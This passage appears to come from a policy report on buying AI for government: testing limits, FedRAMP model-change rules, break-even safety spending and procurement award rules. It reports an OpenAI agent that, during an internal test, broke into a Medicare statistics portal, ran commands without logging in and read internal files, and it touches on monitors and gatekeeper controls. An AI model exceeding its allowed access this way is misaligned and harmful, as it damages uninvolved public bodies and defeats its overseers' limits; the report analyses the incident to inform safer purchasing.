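A large language model learns its behaviour from data. Nobody has written a full specification of good behaviour to prove it against, and the model has billions of numerical settings, compared with 8,700 lines of code in seL4. In 2026 no supplier can prove that such a model will behave well in general, but suppliers can offer good evidence about other parts of the system.

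The strongest evidence concerns the software around the model. If the benefits chatbot can reach files only through a small program that checks who has logged in, the claim that users can't open each other's files depends on that program and not on the model. The supplier can test the program thoroughly or even prove it correct. A similar program can block any payment the chatbot tries to make above £500 until an official approves it. But the supplier can't assure the official's judgement, and an official who approves 300 payments an hour adds little protection.

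Claims about monitoring are weaker. A supplier can plant attacks and measure how many its monitor catches, but that doesn't show how the monitor would handle an attack nobody has thought of.

For the model's own answers, the supplier can offer only test results that hold within tested bounds. If testers put 3,000 realistic questions to the chatbot and get no dangerous answers, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of tests), provided that real users ask similar questions. An office that handles a million questions a year could still get up to 1,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 questions without a failure. If each question costs 50 pence to run and mark, the bill rises from £1,500 to £150,000. Even then, the result wouldn't apply to users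 who deliberately look for questions that make the model fail, or to the next version of the model.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research. In 2024, ARIA set out to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this.

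ARIA cancelled that award in 2025 before choosing a winner, because the programme's leaders had come to expect that many of the capabilities they wanted would soon arrive anyway (ARIA, 2025). The agency moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026). Ammann, who directs the programme, also thinks that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks each result.

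Ammann accepts that some proofs about neural networks may be out of reach, such as a direct proof that a network controlling a power grid will keep it stable. One alternative is a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence guarantees the property. Another is to add a monitor that switches to a backup controller when something goes wrong, and then certify the whole system's behavior. Using a backup suits a power grid better than a chatbot, whose only obvious backup is to refuse to answer or pass the user to a person.

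If AI agents can do most of the proving, both F and R should fall, because much of the cost of proof is specialist labour. People would still have to check that the specification describes what they want, and the Mail Guard shows how easily that can go wrong. There is some evidence that proved software holds up in use. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But HACMS doesn't show how much AI will lower the cost of proof, and ARIA's programme hasn't shown that yet either.

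### When the model changes before the approval arrives

Few customers outside defence ever wanted machines like LOCK, and by the time the LOCK team finished its follow-on work in 1991, networked PCs had replaced the shared computers the system was designed for. Language models change much faster. Epoch AI finds that a new model overtakes the leading one after a median of about seven weeks.

FedRAMP approvals used to take over a year on average, long enough for the lead to change about seven times. By 2025 they were much faster. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reported a GSA estimate of about five weeks. GSA (2025) counted 114 approvals in the fiscal year by July, more than double the previous year's total, and FedRAMP (2025) then put its final review at under 30 days. These times understate the full process, because FedRAMP had given five weeks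 as its typical review time, which excludes the work a provider does before submitting. GSA (2025) also opened a priority route for AI chat services, but only for providers that could meet the requirements within two months of qualifying, and two months is longer than the typical lead.

A fast first approval helps little if every new model needs its own approval. Under the older process that FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes, a provider needed the agency's permission to add a model to an approved AI service. The provider submitted a request, an assessor wrote a test plan and the agency approved it. After the change, the assessor ran the tests and the agency decided whether to accept the result.

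The 2026 rules replace most of these requests with notices. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider that adds a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services only has to tell its customers within 10 business days afterwards. If a new AI capability affects federal data in a different way, for example by training on it, the provider must give notice at least 30 business days before starting work on the change. FedRAMP can still require a provider under a corrective plan to get approval in advance.

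| Step | Time | What remains of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval under the old backlog | Over a year | Nothing |
| Government review in mid-2025 | About five weeks | Two weeks |
| Advance notice of a new AI capability that affects federal data differently | Six weeks | One week at most |
| Adding a model to an approved AI service | No wait; notice up to two weeks afterwards | All seven weeks |

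The change should also save providers money. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the old permission requirement one of the largest historical reasons for building separate government versions of cloud services. A provider that sells one version to everyone can spread the cost of assuring it across commercial customers too.

The new rules save time by dropping a check before use. That is reasonable for data security, because a new model behind the same login and access limits shouldn't be able to reach more data than the old one. It is harder to defend for the model's behaviour, because agency staff could use a new model for two weeks before anyone tells them about it. The notice must include a security impact analysis, but it doesn't have to include a test of how the model answers. GSA's AI contracting rule also requires notices of model changes, but these don't replace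 such a test.

An agency can fill the gap by contractually requiring the supplier to test each new model on a fixed set of questions and to keep the old one running if the results get worse. With the chatbot's 3,000 questions at 50 pence each, testing a new model every seven weeks would cost about £11,000 a year. The 300,000-question test would cost about £1.1 million a year.

An agency can also choose not to switch whenever a new model takes the lead. A model that answers benefits queries well in March will usually still do so in May, and an office that changes models once a year pays to repeat the assurance work only once a year. Waiting is riskier for a team defending a network, because attackers may already be using the newer model. The supplier can force a change by retiring the old version, so a buyer that wants to keep a tested model needs to agree before signing how long the supplier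 will keep running it.

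## Working out whether a safety premium is worth paying

Testing every new model behind the benefits chatbot would cost about £11,000 a year with 3,000 questions and £1.1 million with 300,000. To choose between the two tests, the benefits office needs to know how far the bigger one would lower the chance of a serious failure, and what that failure would cost. It will never know either figure exactly, but it can work out how far the bigger test would have to lower that chance to pay for itself. The amounts and probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

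### The break-even risk reduction

Suppose a cheap product leaves an agency with a chance p₀ of a loss L in any year. A safer product lowers that chance to p₁ but costs an extra π a year. On average, the agency loses p₀L a year with the cheap product. With the safer one it loses p₁L and also pays π. The safer product is therefore worth buying if

(p₀ − p₁) × L ≥ π

Dividing by L gives the break-even risk reduction, π/L. If the premium is £2 million a year and the loss would be £400 million, the safer product has to lower the yearly chance of loss by at least 0.5 percentage points to justify the premium.

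How demanding a half-point reduction is depends on the starting risk. If the cheap product has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the safer one needs to remove a tenth of the risk. If the chance is only 0.3 per cent, no product is worth a £2 million premium, because even removing the whole risk would save only £1.2 million a year. A buyer therefore needs an estimate of the starting risk to judge a seller's promise to "cut risk by 80 per cent".

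Some tools limit the damage from a failure without making it less likely. If a monitor leaves the yearly chance of a breach at 1 per cent but cuts the loss from £400 million to £200 million, it saves £2 million a year on average. Halving the chance of a £400 million loss to 0.5 per cent would save the same amount.

A buyer can estimate the starting risk from past incidents or from insurance prices. An insurer that charges £6 million a year for £400 million of cover probably puts the chance of a full claim below 1.5 per cent, since its price also has to cover its costs and profit. New AI products have short records, so these estimates will be rough. It therefore helps to calculate the break-even figure first and then check whether any plausible estimate would reach it.

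For the benefits office, the bigger test costs about £1.09 million a year more than the smaller one. If a serious failure would cost £20 million, the bigger test has to lower the annual chance of one by more than 5 percentage points to be worth the extra money. An office that thinks its chatbot has a 2 per cent annual chance of such a failure can use the smaller test.

### When the purchase is an evaluation

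An evaluation lowers risk only if someone acts on the result by fixing the system or holding it back, and the result is sometimes wrong. Let q be the chance that the system has a serious flaw, s the chance that the test detects such a flaw, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm when there is none. There are four possible outcomes.

| System | Test result | Chance | Effect, before the fee |
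|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | Detected | q·s | The buyer avoids a loss of L |
| Serious flaw | Missed | q·(1−s) | No change |
| No serious flaw | False alarm | (1−q)·f | Needless delay costs D |
| No serious flaw | Pass | (1−q)·(1−f) | No change |

Multiplying each effect by its chance, adding them up and subtracting the fee C gives

Net value = q·s·L − (1−q)·f·D − C

L is the average loss avoided by catching the flaw, minus the cost of the repair. A flaw with a one-in-four chance of causing a £200 million loss gives an L of £50 million if the repair costs nothing. The formula also assumes that a missed flaw leaves the buyer no worse off than if it had not tested, so it overstates the value of testing if officials respond to a pass by dropping other safeguards.

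Suppose q is 10 per cent, s is 60 per cent, L is £50 million, f is 10 per cent, D is £5 million and C is £1 million, a fee within the range that UK AISI has paid. On average, detecting flaws is worth £3 million and false alarms cost £450,000, so the net value after the fee is £1.55 million. The buyer can then change one input at a time until the net value falls to zero.

| Input | Illustrative value | Break-even value, other inputs unchanged |
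|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw, q | 10% | 4.9% |
| Chance of detecting it, s | 60% | 29% |
| Loss avoided, L | £50 million | £24.2 million |
| False-alarm rate, f | 10% | 44% |
| Cost of needless delay, D | £5 million | £22.2 million |
| Fee, C | £1 million | £2.55 million |

The evaluation would still be worth buying if the false-alarm rate quadrupled, but not if q, s or L fell by a little over half. A buyer with a week to check the numbers should therefore spend it on q, s and L. Many buyers would focus on the fee instead, because it is the only figure they know precisely.

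### What British and American guidance asks for

Both governments already tell officials to do something like this. UK departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant spending. *The Green Book* distinguishes the cost of preventing a risk from the costs of damage and repair, and allows a project to include prevention only where it costs less than the risk it removes. Officials must also work out "switching values" for their preferred option, which are the values an assumption would have to reach for the option to stop being worth the money. The break-even risk reduction is one such value, and the last column of the table above contains six more.

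HM Treasury accepts that officials can't put a price on everything, and gives national security, including cyber security, as an example. In such cases, they can calculate how much the unpriced benefit would need to be worth for the project to break even, then use past evidence to explain whether that is likely. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury found that decision makers still put too much weight on benefit-cost ratios, and said that a ratio below one, where the priced benefits are less than the costs, doesn't automatically mean poor value. The Government Actuary's Department makes a similar point in *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) about decisions with uncertain effects over long periods. A department could therefore buy a safety tool with 80p of measurable benefit for each pound spent, though it should expect to have to justify the other 20p.

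The main US guidance on spending is much older, dating from 1992. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text in April 2025, revoking a 2023 revision. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) tells agencies to weight each outcome by its probability, use objective probabilities where possible, and show how the result changes when the main assumptions change. An agency may add a worst-case estimate if it explains why and states how biased the estimate is.

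Agencies must follow the circular when they send OMB analyses in support of budget or legislative proposals, but it is only a suggestion for their internal planning. It applies to programmes whose measurable effects last three years or more, so an agency buying a single evaluation will often not have to follow it.

Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes break-even analysis as a common method for handling benefits that are hard to price. In its example, a rule to protect water quality costs $105 million a year, so officials must judge whether cleaner rivers and streams could reasonably be worth that much. Guidance doesn't guarantee good analysis, however. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* reports that agencies often fail to follow OMB's separate instructions for analysing regulations.

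British and American officials could reach different answers about the same purchase. For spending that isn't justified by savings to the government, OMB asks for an extra calculation that raises the cost by 25 per cent, because taxes do some economic damage. That would raise the break-even reduction in the first example from 0.5 to 0.625 points. HM Treasury tells officials to leave the cost of raising taxes out of most appraisals, but requires them to correct for optimism by increasing expected costs and reducing expected benefits. A seller might claim that its product lowers risk by 0.7 points, which is more than the 0.5 needed. If officials add 20 per cent to the £2 million premium and take 25 per cent off the claimed benefit, the break-even reduction rises to 0.6 points and the expected reduction falls to 0.525.

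### Costs over the product's life

The premium π should include everything extra that the safer product requires, including the time staff spend reviewing a monitor's warnings. Many safety tools also cost more at the start. If K is the extra cost up front and m the extra cost each year, the break-even risk reduction becomes

(K/A + m) / L

where A is the number of years of use, with later years counting for less. This reduction in the weight of later years is called discounting. HM Treasury sets the rate at 3.5 per cent a year after inflation for the first 30 years, so five years of use gives an A of about 4.5.

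Suppose a tool costs £4 million to install and £1 million a year to run, and the loss is again £400 million. Over five years, the premium is £1.89 million a year and the break-even reduction is 0.47 percentage points. If a change of model makes the tool useless after one year, the break-even reduction rises to about 1.3 points. The discount rate matters far less. At the 7 per cent that OMB prescribes for public investments, the five-year figure is 0.49 points, so a buyer should worry more about how long the tool will last. HM Treasury's standard period for proposals other than buildings and infrastructure is ten years, which would be a risky assumption for software tied to one language model.

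Discounting matters more for distant losses. A loss of 400 million in 30 years counts as 143 million today at the British rate and only 53 million at the American one. The US rules also use a lower rate for an agency's own savings, based on what the government pays to borrow. OMB (2026) puts the five-year borrowing rate at 1.3 per cent after inflation. A $1 million loss in five years therefore counts as $937,000 today if it would fall on the agency's budget and $713,000 if it would fall on the public.

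### Harm to people outside the contract

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister gave to parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without logging in, read parts of internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

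Services Australia had no part in the test, but its staff had to investigate the breach and secure the portal, with some analysts working overnight. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review. The agent may also have affected three other public bodies, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Without an official figure for these costs, nobody can put a value on L for this case. But OpenAI would have paid for tighter limits on the agent, while much of the benefit would have gone to Australian public bodies. OpenAI did face some consequences. The prime minister complained to its chief executive, and the taskforce is considering whether anyone broke the law.

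The breach also shows that an evaluation can cause harm. If a test has a chance h of causing a loss H to outsiders, the buyer should subtract h·H from the net value. A 1 per cent chance of a £10 million loss reduces the value by £100,000, so a sealed test environment that removed the risk would be worth up to that amount.

UK and US guidance tells officials to count losses outside the agency, but mainly those within their own country. HM Treasury includes losses to other public bodies, businesses and households, and usually limits the count to UK residents. OMB focuses on US citizens and asks agencies to report effects abroad separately. Suppose a £2 million premium lowers the yearly chance of a failure by 0.5 percentage points, and the failure would cost the buying agency £100 million, others in the UK £200 million and people abroad £200 million.

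| Whose losses the agency counts | Total loss | Average yearly saving | Saving minus premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | £100 million | £0.5 million | −£1.5 million |
| Its own and other UK losses | £300 million | £1.5 million | −£0.5 million |
| All losses, including those abroad | £500 million | £2.5 million | +£0.5 million |

A British agency following the usual rule would reject this purchase, although the world would gain from it. This limit matters more for AI agents than for most things governments buy, because an agent with an internet connection can reach a server in Canberra as easily as one in London. The agency could at least show the foreign losses on a separate line, as OMB asks, so that a minister can decide whether to count them.

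### Findings that nobody acts on

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia until 10 September. It sent the warning to an inbox for public tip-offs, and, according to Information Age, nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government will also examine why its own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

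The evaluation formula assumes that someone acts on every warning. If a is the chance that someone does, and people ignore true and false warnings equally often, then

Net value = a × [q·s·L − (1−q)·f·D] − C

In the earlier example, the part in brackets is worth £2.55 million. If people act on half the warnings, the net value falls from £1.55 million to £275,000. If they act on fewer than about 39 per cent, the evaluation isn't worth its fee, however accurate it is. An evaluator that can't order anyone to fix a system should usually assume a lower value of a than a regulator that can.

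Raising *a* can be cheaper than improving the test. If spending £50,000 on a duty officer with authority to halt a launch raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, the evaluation becomes £765,000 more valuable. The contract can also specify who receives an urgent finding and how soon that person must respond, because delay reduces how much harm can be prevented. The Medicare warning took 83 days to arrive. If a flaw is equally dangerous on every day of a year, a warning that late can prevent at most 77 per cent of the year's harm.

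### Rare disasters and shared failures

For very large losses, the break-even reduction is tiny. A £2 million premium against a £40 billion loss breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of that loss by only 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. A reduction this small is almost impossible to demonstrate, even if it sounds easy to achieve. Under the rule of three used for the chatbot's test questions, it would take 60,000 years of failure-free use, or one year across 60,000 similar systems, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 20,000 years. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the individual steps that would lead to the disaster.

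Common summaries of risk can also leave out rare losses. A system with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a £400 million loss has a more than 90 per cent chance of going five years without one. The P90 loss over those five years, the figure that nine outcomes in ten don't exceed, is therefore zero, although the average loss is £8 million a year. HM Treasury warns that P90 values often miss such "tail risks".

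Another weakness of averages is that one loss of £40 billion counts the same as 100 losses of £400 million. Most people would pay extra to avoid the single huge loss. OMB illustrates this with a cautious person who values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $45, less than its average payoff of $50. A national government can easily absorb a £400 million loss, so the average is a reasonable guide to what it should pay to avoid one. For a £40 billion loss, the average probably understates what a government should be willing to pay.

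HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting includes a 1 per cent allowance for catastrophic risk in the standard discount rate. Officials use the same allowance for every project, including those meant to make a catastrophe less likely. This makes little difference to a five-year contract but could matter for a programme whose main benefits are decades away.

A loss is also harder to absorb when many agencies suffer it together. Suppose 20 agencies each have a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing £20 million. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 1 in 26,000. If they all rely on one model with the same hidden flaw, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 20 fail at once. Their combined average loss is £8 million a year in both cases. But in a joint failure, no agency can cover for another, and all of them need the same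 few specialists. If that raises the loss to £30 million each, a joint failure loses £600 million, and the combined average loss rises to £12 million a year.

A joint purchase is also much easier to justify when agencies share a system. If fixing the flaw costs £2 million a year, an agency that would lose £20 million needs the fix to cut its risk by 10 percentage points, which is five times its entire risk, so it will always refuse. A central buyer acting for all 20 agencies would need a cut of only a third of a point against the £600 million loss. This is a strong argument for having a body such as GSA buy safety work on widely used models, rather than leaving it to each agency.

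### Can invented probabilities justify any purchase?

An official who wants to buy something can use these formulas to justify it by assuming a large enough loss. With L set at £1 trillion, a £2 million premium breaks even if the product cuts the probability of that loss by 1 in 500,000, and nobody can show that it won't. Every rival vendor could use the same loss, so the formula would justify buying all their products. How officials frame a question can also change the answer. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) makes this point about environmental benefits, and concludes that decision makers have to choose the framing themselves.

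This is a serious problem, but refusing to estimate doesn't avoid it. An official who buys the cheapest product because the risk is "too uncertain" is acting as if the safer one would lower the risk by less than π/L, which is also a probability estimate, though nobody has had to write it down.

Reporting a range shows how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose a buyer finds that 3 of 40 comparable systems turned out to have a serious flaw. Its best estimate of q is 7.5 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent range runs from about 1.6 to 20 per cent. With the other inputs from the earlier example, the evaluation could lose about £1 million or gain about £4.6 million, with a central estimate of a £790,000 gain. Reporting only the central estimate would hide this uncertainty. The range also helps the buyer see that data on more systems would be worth having before it commits to a long contract.

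An agency can also publish its estimates before it sees any bids, so that an official who later wants to buy a favoured product has to change a published number and explain why. The agency might put the loss at £200 million to £600 million and the starting risk at 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, citing the incidents behind each figure, and promise to pay a premium only if the product breaks even at £400 million and 1 per cent. A £2 million premium would then have to remove half the risk. The agency should also state that no product could justify that premium at the low end of both ranges, and that removing a sixth of the risk would be enough at the high end.

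An agency will be much less tempted to inflate L if it compares several ways to reduce the same risk. Suppose a £2 million monitor lowers the chance of a loss by 0.5 points, and a £300,000 limit on what the chatbot can access lowers it by 0.4. The limit costs £750,000 per point and the monitor £4 million. Raising L makes both look better but doesn't change which is cheaper per point. The agency should buy the limit first, then decide whether the monitor is worth £2 million given the remaining risk.

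An agency can still publish bad estimates, but for fairly common losses it can later find out whether they were wrong. OMB recommends going back to check whether predicted benefits occurred, and an agency that does so after each purchase will gradually replace its guesses with data. It will never build up such a record for a disaster that might happen once in 20,000 years. For such a disaster, an agency would do better to set a fixed budget and choose the cheapest credible ways to lower the risk than to base its spending on an enormous L.

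## How award rules let a dearer, safer bid win or lose

An agency can calculate that a safer AI system is worth its extra cost and still end up buying the cheaper one. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires US evaluators to judge bids only on the factors in the published request. If the request doesn't mention safety, a bidder gets no credit for excellent safety evidence.

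Suppose a buyer receives two bids for an AI system. Bid A costs £10 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Bid B costs £13 million and scores 85, because its supplier has done more safety testing. Either can win, depending on which award rules the buyer chose.

### Minimum requirement, scored factor or contract duty

A buyer can make safety a minimum that every bid must meet, a factor that earns marks, or a duty the winner must carry out after signing. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose a similar scheme for how people supervise AI systems. They add acceptance conditions, which are tests a system must pass before staff start using it. In their example, a public case-handling system must let an official override every AI recommendation and log both the recommendation and the final decision. The proposal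 is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether such clauses lead to better purchases.

For the benefits chatbot, the minimum might be a pass on the 3,000-question test, so no bidder could skip the test to offer a lower price. But a supplier that had run 300,000 questions would gain nothing from the extra work. A very demanding minimum can also leave the buyer with only one bidder.

Giving marks for safety rewards suppliers that do more, but a rival can make up for poor safety with a low price. A buyer can prevent this by setting a minimum safety standard that every bid must meet, whatever its price, and giving marks for exceeding it.

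A contract duty, such as retesting each new model, binds whoever wins, so it doesn't help the buyer choose the safer supplier. It is also worth little if nobody checks the results. Bidders need to see the duty in the request so that they can include it in their prices. A buyer that adds it later has to negotiate the cost with a supplier that no longer faces competition. Under US rules, anything bidders say in presentations, including promises, must also be written into the contract if the parties want it to be a material term.

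### US award methods after the 2025 rewrite

An executive order of April 2025 required officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation back to what is required by law or needed for sound purchasing. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council then posted replacement text for agencies to adopt before any formal change to the regulation. Nearly all have done so, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA switched to the new Part 15, which covers negotiated contracts, on 3 November 2025 under the memo *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15* (Koses, 2025). The Defense Department followed on 16 March 2026.

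The council proposed the formal version on 18 September 2026 and is taking comments until 19 October. Meanwhile the official code has kept the old wording, which *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process* (2026) shows in the March 2026 edition. So someone who looks up the regulation may find text that most contracting officers no longer use.

The rewrite keeps the lowest price technically acceptable method. The agency publishes its minimum requirements, marks each bid pass or fail, and gives the contract to the cheapest bid that passes. If bids A and B both pass, A wins because it is cheaper, and B gets no credit for its extra testing.

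Civilian agencies can use this method only if they can describe their minimum requirements clearly and completely, and expect little or no value from a bid that exceeds them. They must also need little or no subjective judgement to evaluate the bids, and the lowest price must reflect the total cost, including operation and support. The contracting officer has to record why the method is justified.

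Few purchases of AI for sensitive work should pass these tests. If an agency would value a lower rate of dangerous answers than its minimum requirement allows, it can't say that a better bid is worth nothing to it. Buying a cheap monitor that raises many false alarms may fail the condition on total cost, because the agency must also pay staff to review the alarms.

Civilian agencies must also avoid the method "to the maximum extent practicable" when a purchase is mainly for IT services, cybersecurity services, advanced electronic testing or other knowledge-based professional services. That wording allows exceptions. Because the list refers to services, an agency could also argue that it doesn't cover an ordinary software licence, although the other conditions would still apply.

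The Defense Department has tighter limits. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) adds that the goods must be mostly expendable, nontechnical or short-lived, and that a different method would bring little or no extra innovation. It bans the method for protective equipment and critical aviation parts whose failure could cause combat casualties. AI systems aren't on that list, but the department requires its buyers to score supply-chain risk for certain IT systems, which sets a precedent for making a safety factor compulsory.

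The main alternative is the best-value tradeoff, which lets an agency choose a bid that is neither the cheapest nor the best. To choose a higher-priced bid, the agency must expect benefits that "merit the additional cost". The request must list the award criteria and their relative importance. It must also state whether the non-price criteria together count for significantly more than price, about the same or significantly less. *C-6 Comparing Key Characteristics*, an official comparison of the two methods, recommends a tradeoff where the government can tell better bids from worse ones and might pay more for a better one.

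The new text also describes two approaches that the old Part 15 didn't. In the first, the agency ranks bids on quality alone and takes the best one if its price is fair and reasonable. This suits a purchase where failure would be disastrous, but the agency can't choose a slightly worse bid at a much lower price. In the second, phased acquisition, the agency makes separate awards at different stages. For example, it could pay three suppliers for a short trial under simulated attack, then buy the full system from the one that did best.

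| US approach | How the agency chooses | Result for bids A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price technically acceptable | Cheapest bid that passes | A wins if it passes |
| Best-value tradeoff | An official weighs quality against price | B wins if its extra quality is worth £3 million |
| Highest technically rated | Best quality at a fair and reasonable price | B wins if £13 million is a fair price |
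| Phased acquisition | Separate awards at each stage | Depends on what the early stages reveal |

The rewrite also changes the definition of a "deficiency" to any part of a bid that doesn't conform to a material requirement, including anything the request says bidders must meet when they submit. Officials may ask for documents that support an existing offer, but they can't use the request to let a bidder fix a deficiency. An agency that wants a safety test to be a binding condition should therefore ask for the report with the bid.

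Bidders can fix weaknesses in their bids during negotiations. Koses explains that contracting officers must negotiate with every responsible bidder they shortlist, and may then negotiate further with one and not the others. National Law Review's *5 FAR Overhaul Changes Government Contractors Should Watch* (2026) predicts that the formal rule will give officials more freedom to negotiate over weaknesses that don't break a material requirement. An official could then negotiate bid B's price down to £12 million, or get bidder A to add the missing tests. But an official short of money could also persuade bidder B to drop those tests.

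Agencies normally have to consider bidders' past performance, but they can't count a lack of relevant history for or against a bidder. A new AI evaluation company therefore shouldn't lose marks for past performance just because it has never held a government contract.

### Defending the choice against a protest

An American company that loses a contract can protest to GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, so an official's reasons for paying a safety premium have to survive outside review.

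In one decision described by JD Supra, GAO rejected a price premium because the contracting officer had praised the winner in general terms without comparing the bids' strengths or identifying which features were worth the higher price. The decision left officials free to make nearly any reasonable tradeoff, as long as they explain it.

"Excellent approach to safety" would be a poor reason to pay 30 per cent more for bid B. It would be better to record which tests B's supplier had run and A's had not, which failures those tests could catch, and why avoiding those failures is worth £3 million. A break-even calculation can help to show the last of these.

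An agency that chooses the cheaper bid can also lose a protest. JD Supra describes a Court of Federal Claims case in which the agency promised a tradeoff but then asked only whether an offer was "adequate", as if it were looking for the cheapest acceptable offer. The protester won, partly because the price gap was only 6 per cent. A larger gap would have made the agency's decision easier to defend. A bidder with better safety evidence could make the same complaint if an agency ignored that evidence to save a small sum.

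Such a complaint works only if the agency promised a tradeoff between price and quality. In the Export 220Volt case, a losing bidder argued that the words "best value" in a request required the agency to weigh the two. According to PubKGroup, GAO disagreed because choosing the lowest price is also a recognised way of getting best value. A company deciding whether to include expensive safety work should therefore check which factors the agency will score and how much each counts, rather than rely on that phrase.

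Rules proposed in June 2026 may change how companies protest contract awards. FedScoop's *Over 1,000 pages on FAR overhaul heads to formal rulemaking process* describes them as moving protests from GAO to the agencies themselves. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026) describes a milder change, an attempt to make complaints to agencies more useful, with a target of 35 days for handling them. The milder reading seems more likely, because GAO's power to hear protests comes from a statute that the FAR Council can't repeal. If more companies do complain to the agency first, the first review of a premium will more often come from colleagues of the official who chose to pay it.

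### How UK and EU buyers score price

The UK's Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025, requires public bodies to choose the "most advantageous tender", the bid that meets their requirements and does best on the buyer's published award criteria. The previous term was "most economically advantageous tender". Buyers can still give price most of the marks, but the new wording makes it clearer that they don't have to.

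Under the EU's 2014 public procurement directive, national buyers can judge bids on price or cost alone, or on the best ratio of quality to price. Member states may forbid awards based only on price. The European Commission follows separate financial rules for its own purchases, such as the AI Office's tender, but these offer a similar choice between lowest price, lowest cost and best price-quality ratio.

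British and EU buyers often compare bids by calculating a total score for each. A common formula sets a bid's price score at the lowest price offered divided by the bid's own price, times 100. The cheapest bid gets 100, and one that costs twice as much gets 50. The buyer then multiplies the quality and price scores by their weights and adds the results.

Bid A scores 70 for quality and 100 for price, and bid B scores 85 for quality and 76.9 for price. If quality has a weight of 70 per cent and price 30 per cent, B wins with 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 76.9 = 82.6, against 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 79.0 for A. If the weights are 40 per cent for quality and 60 per cent for price, A wins by 88.0 to 80.2 with the same bids.

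| Bid | Price | Quality | Total at 70/30 | Total at 40/60 | Total at 70/30 if C also bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 million | 70 | 79.0 | 88.0 | 49.0 |
| B | £13 million | 85 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| C | £1 | 50 | – | – | 65.0 |

The two bids would tie if quality counted for about 61 per cent of the score. The weights also set the largest premium that B can charge and still win. With 70 per cent on quality and 30 per cent on price, B could charge up to about £15.4 million, or 54 per cent more than A. At 40/60, it could charge up to £11.1 million, or 11 per cent more. A buyer who picks the weights out of habit is therefore also deciding roughly how much extra it will pay for quality, perhaps without noticing.

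Safety is usually only part of the quality score. Suppose it is worth 10 marks out of 100 overall, and a careful bidder gets all 10 while an otherwise identical rival gets 5. Those 5 extra marks would offset a price 20 per cent above the rival's if price were weighted at 30 per cent, but only 9 per cent above if it were weighted at 60 per cent. In UK AISI's £5 million evaluation contract, which weighted price at 20 per cent, they would have offset a price 33 per cent higher. A buyer can do this calculation before publishing the request and compare the result with the cost of the safety work.

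Buyers can also stop bidders from competing on price by fixing the budget and choosing whoever offers the most for it. The review of UK AISI's risk methods is an uncertain example. The notice lists offers between £63,542.92 and £64,000, as a fixed budget might produce, but DSIT gave technical quality and price a weight of 100 each, which suggests that the two counted equally. There was only one bidder, so the weights made no difference.

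A real fixed-budget contest would suit this kind of work. DSIT could have asked several reviewers how many methods they would examine for £64,000, and in what depth. None could then have won by offering to do less for a lower price. But with a fixed budget, the buyer never learns whether someone would have done the same job for £50,000.

### When one bid costs almost nothing

A very low bid can distort the price formula's results. If company C offers a system with a quality score of 50 for £1, it gets the full 100 for price, while the price scores of A and B fall almost to zero. C then wins the 70/30 contest by 65 to B's 59.5, although quality has more than twice the weight of price. Even a perfect system at a normal price would score only about 70, so a £1 bid with a quality score above about 57 would beat any normally priced bid.

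C's bid also removes almost all of the difference between A's and B's price scores. At 40/60, A beats B comfortably when they are the only bidders. Once C joins, A and B both score practically zero on price, so B moves ahead of A, and C wins with 80.

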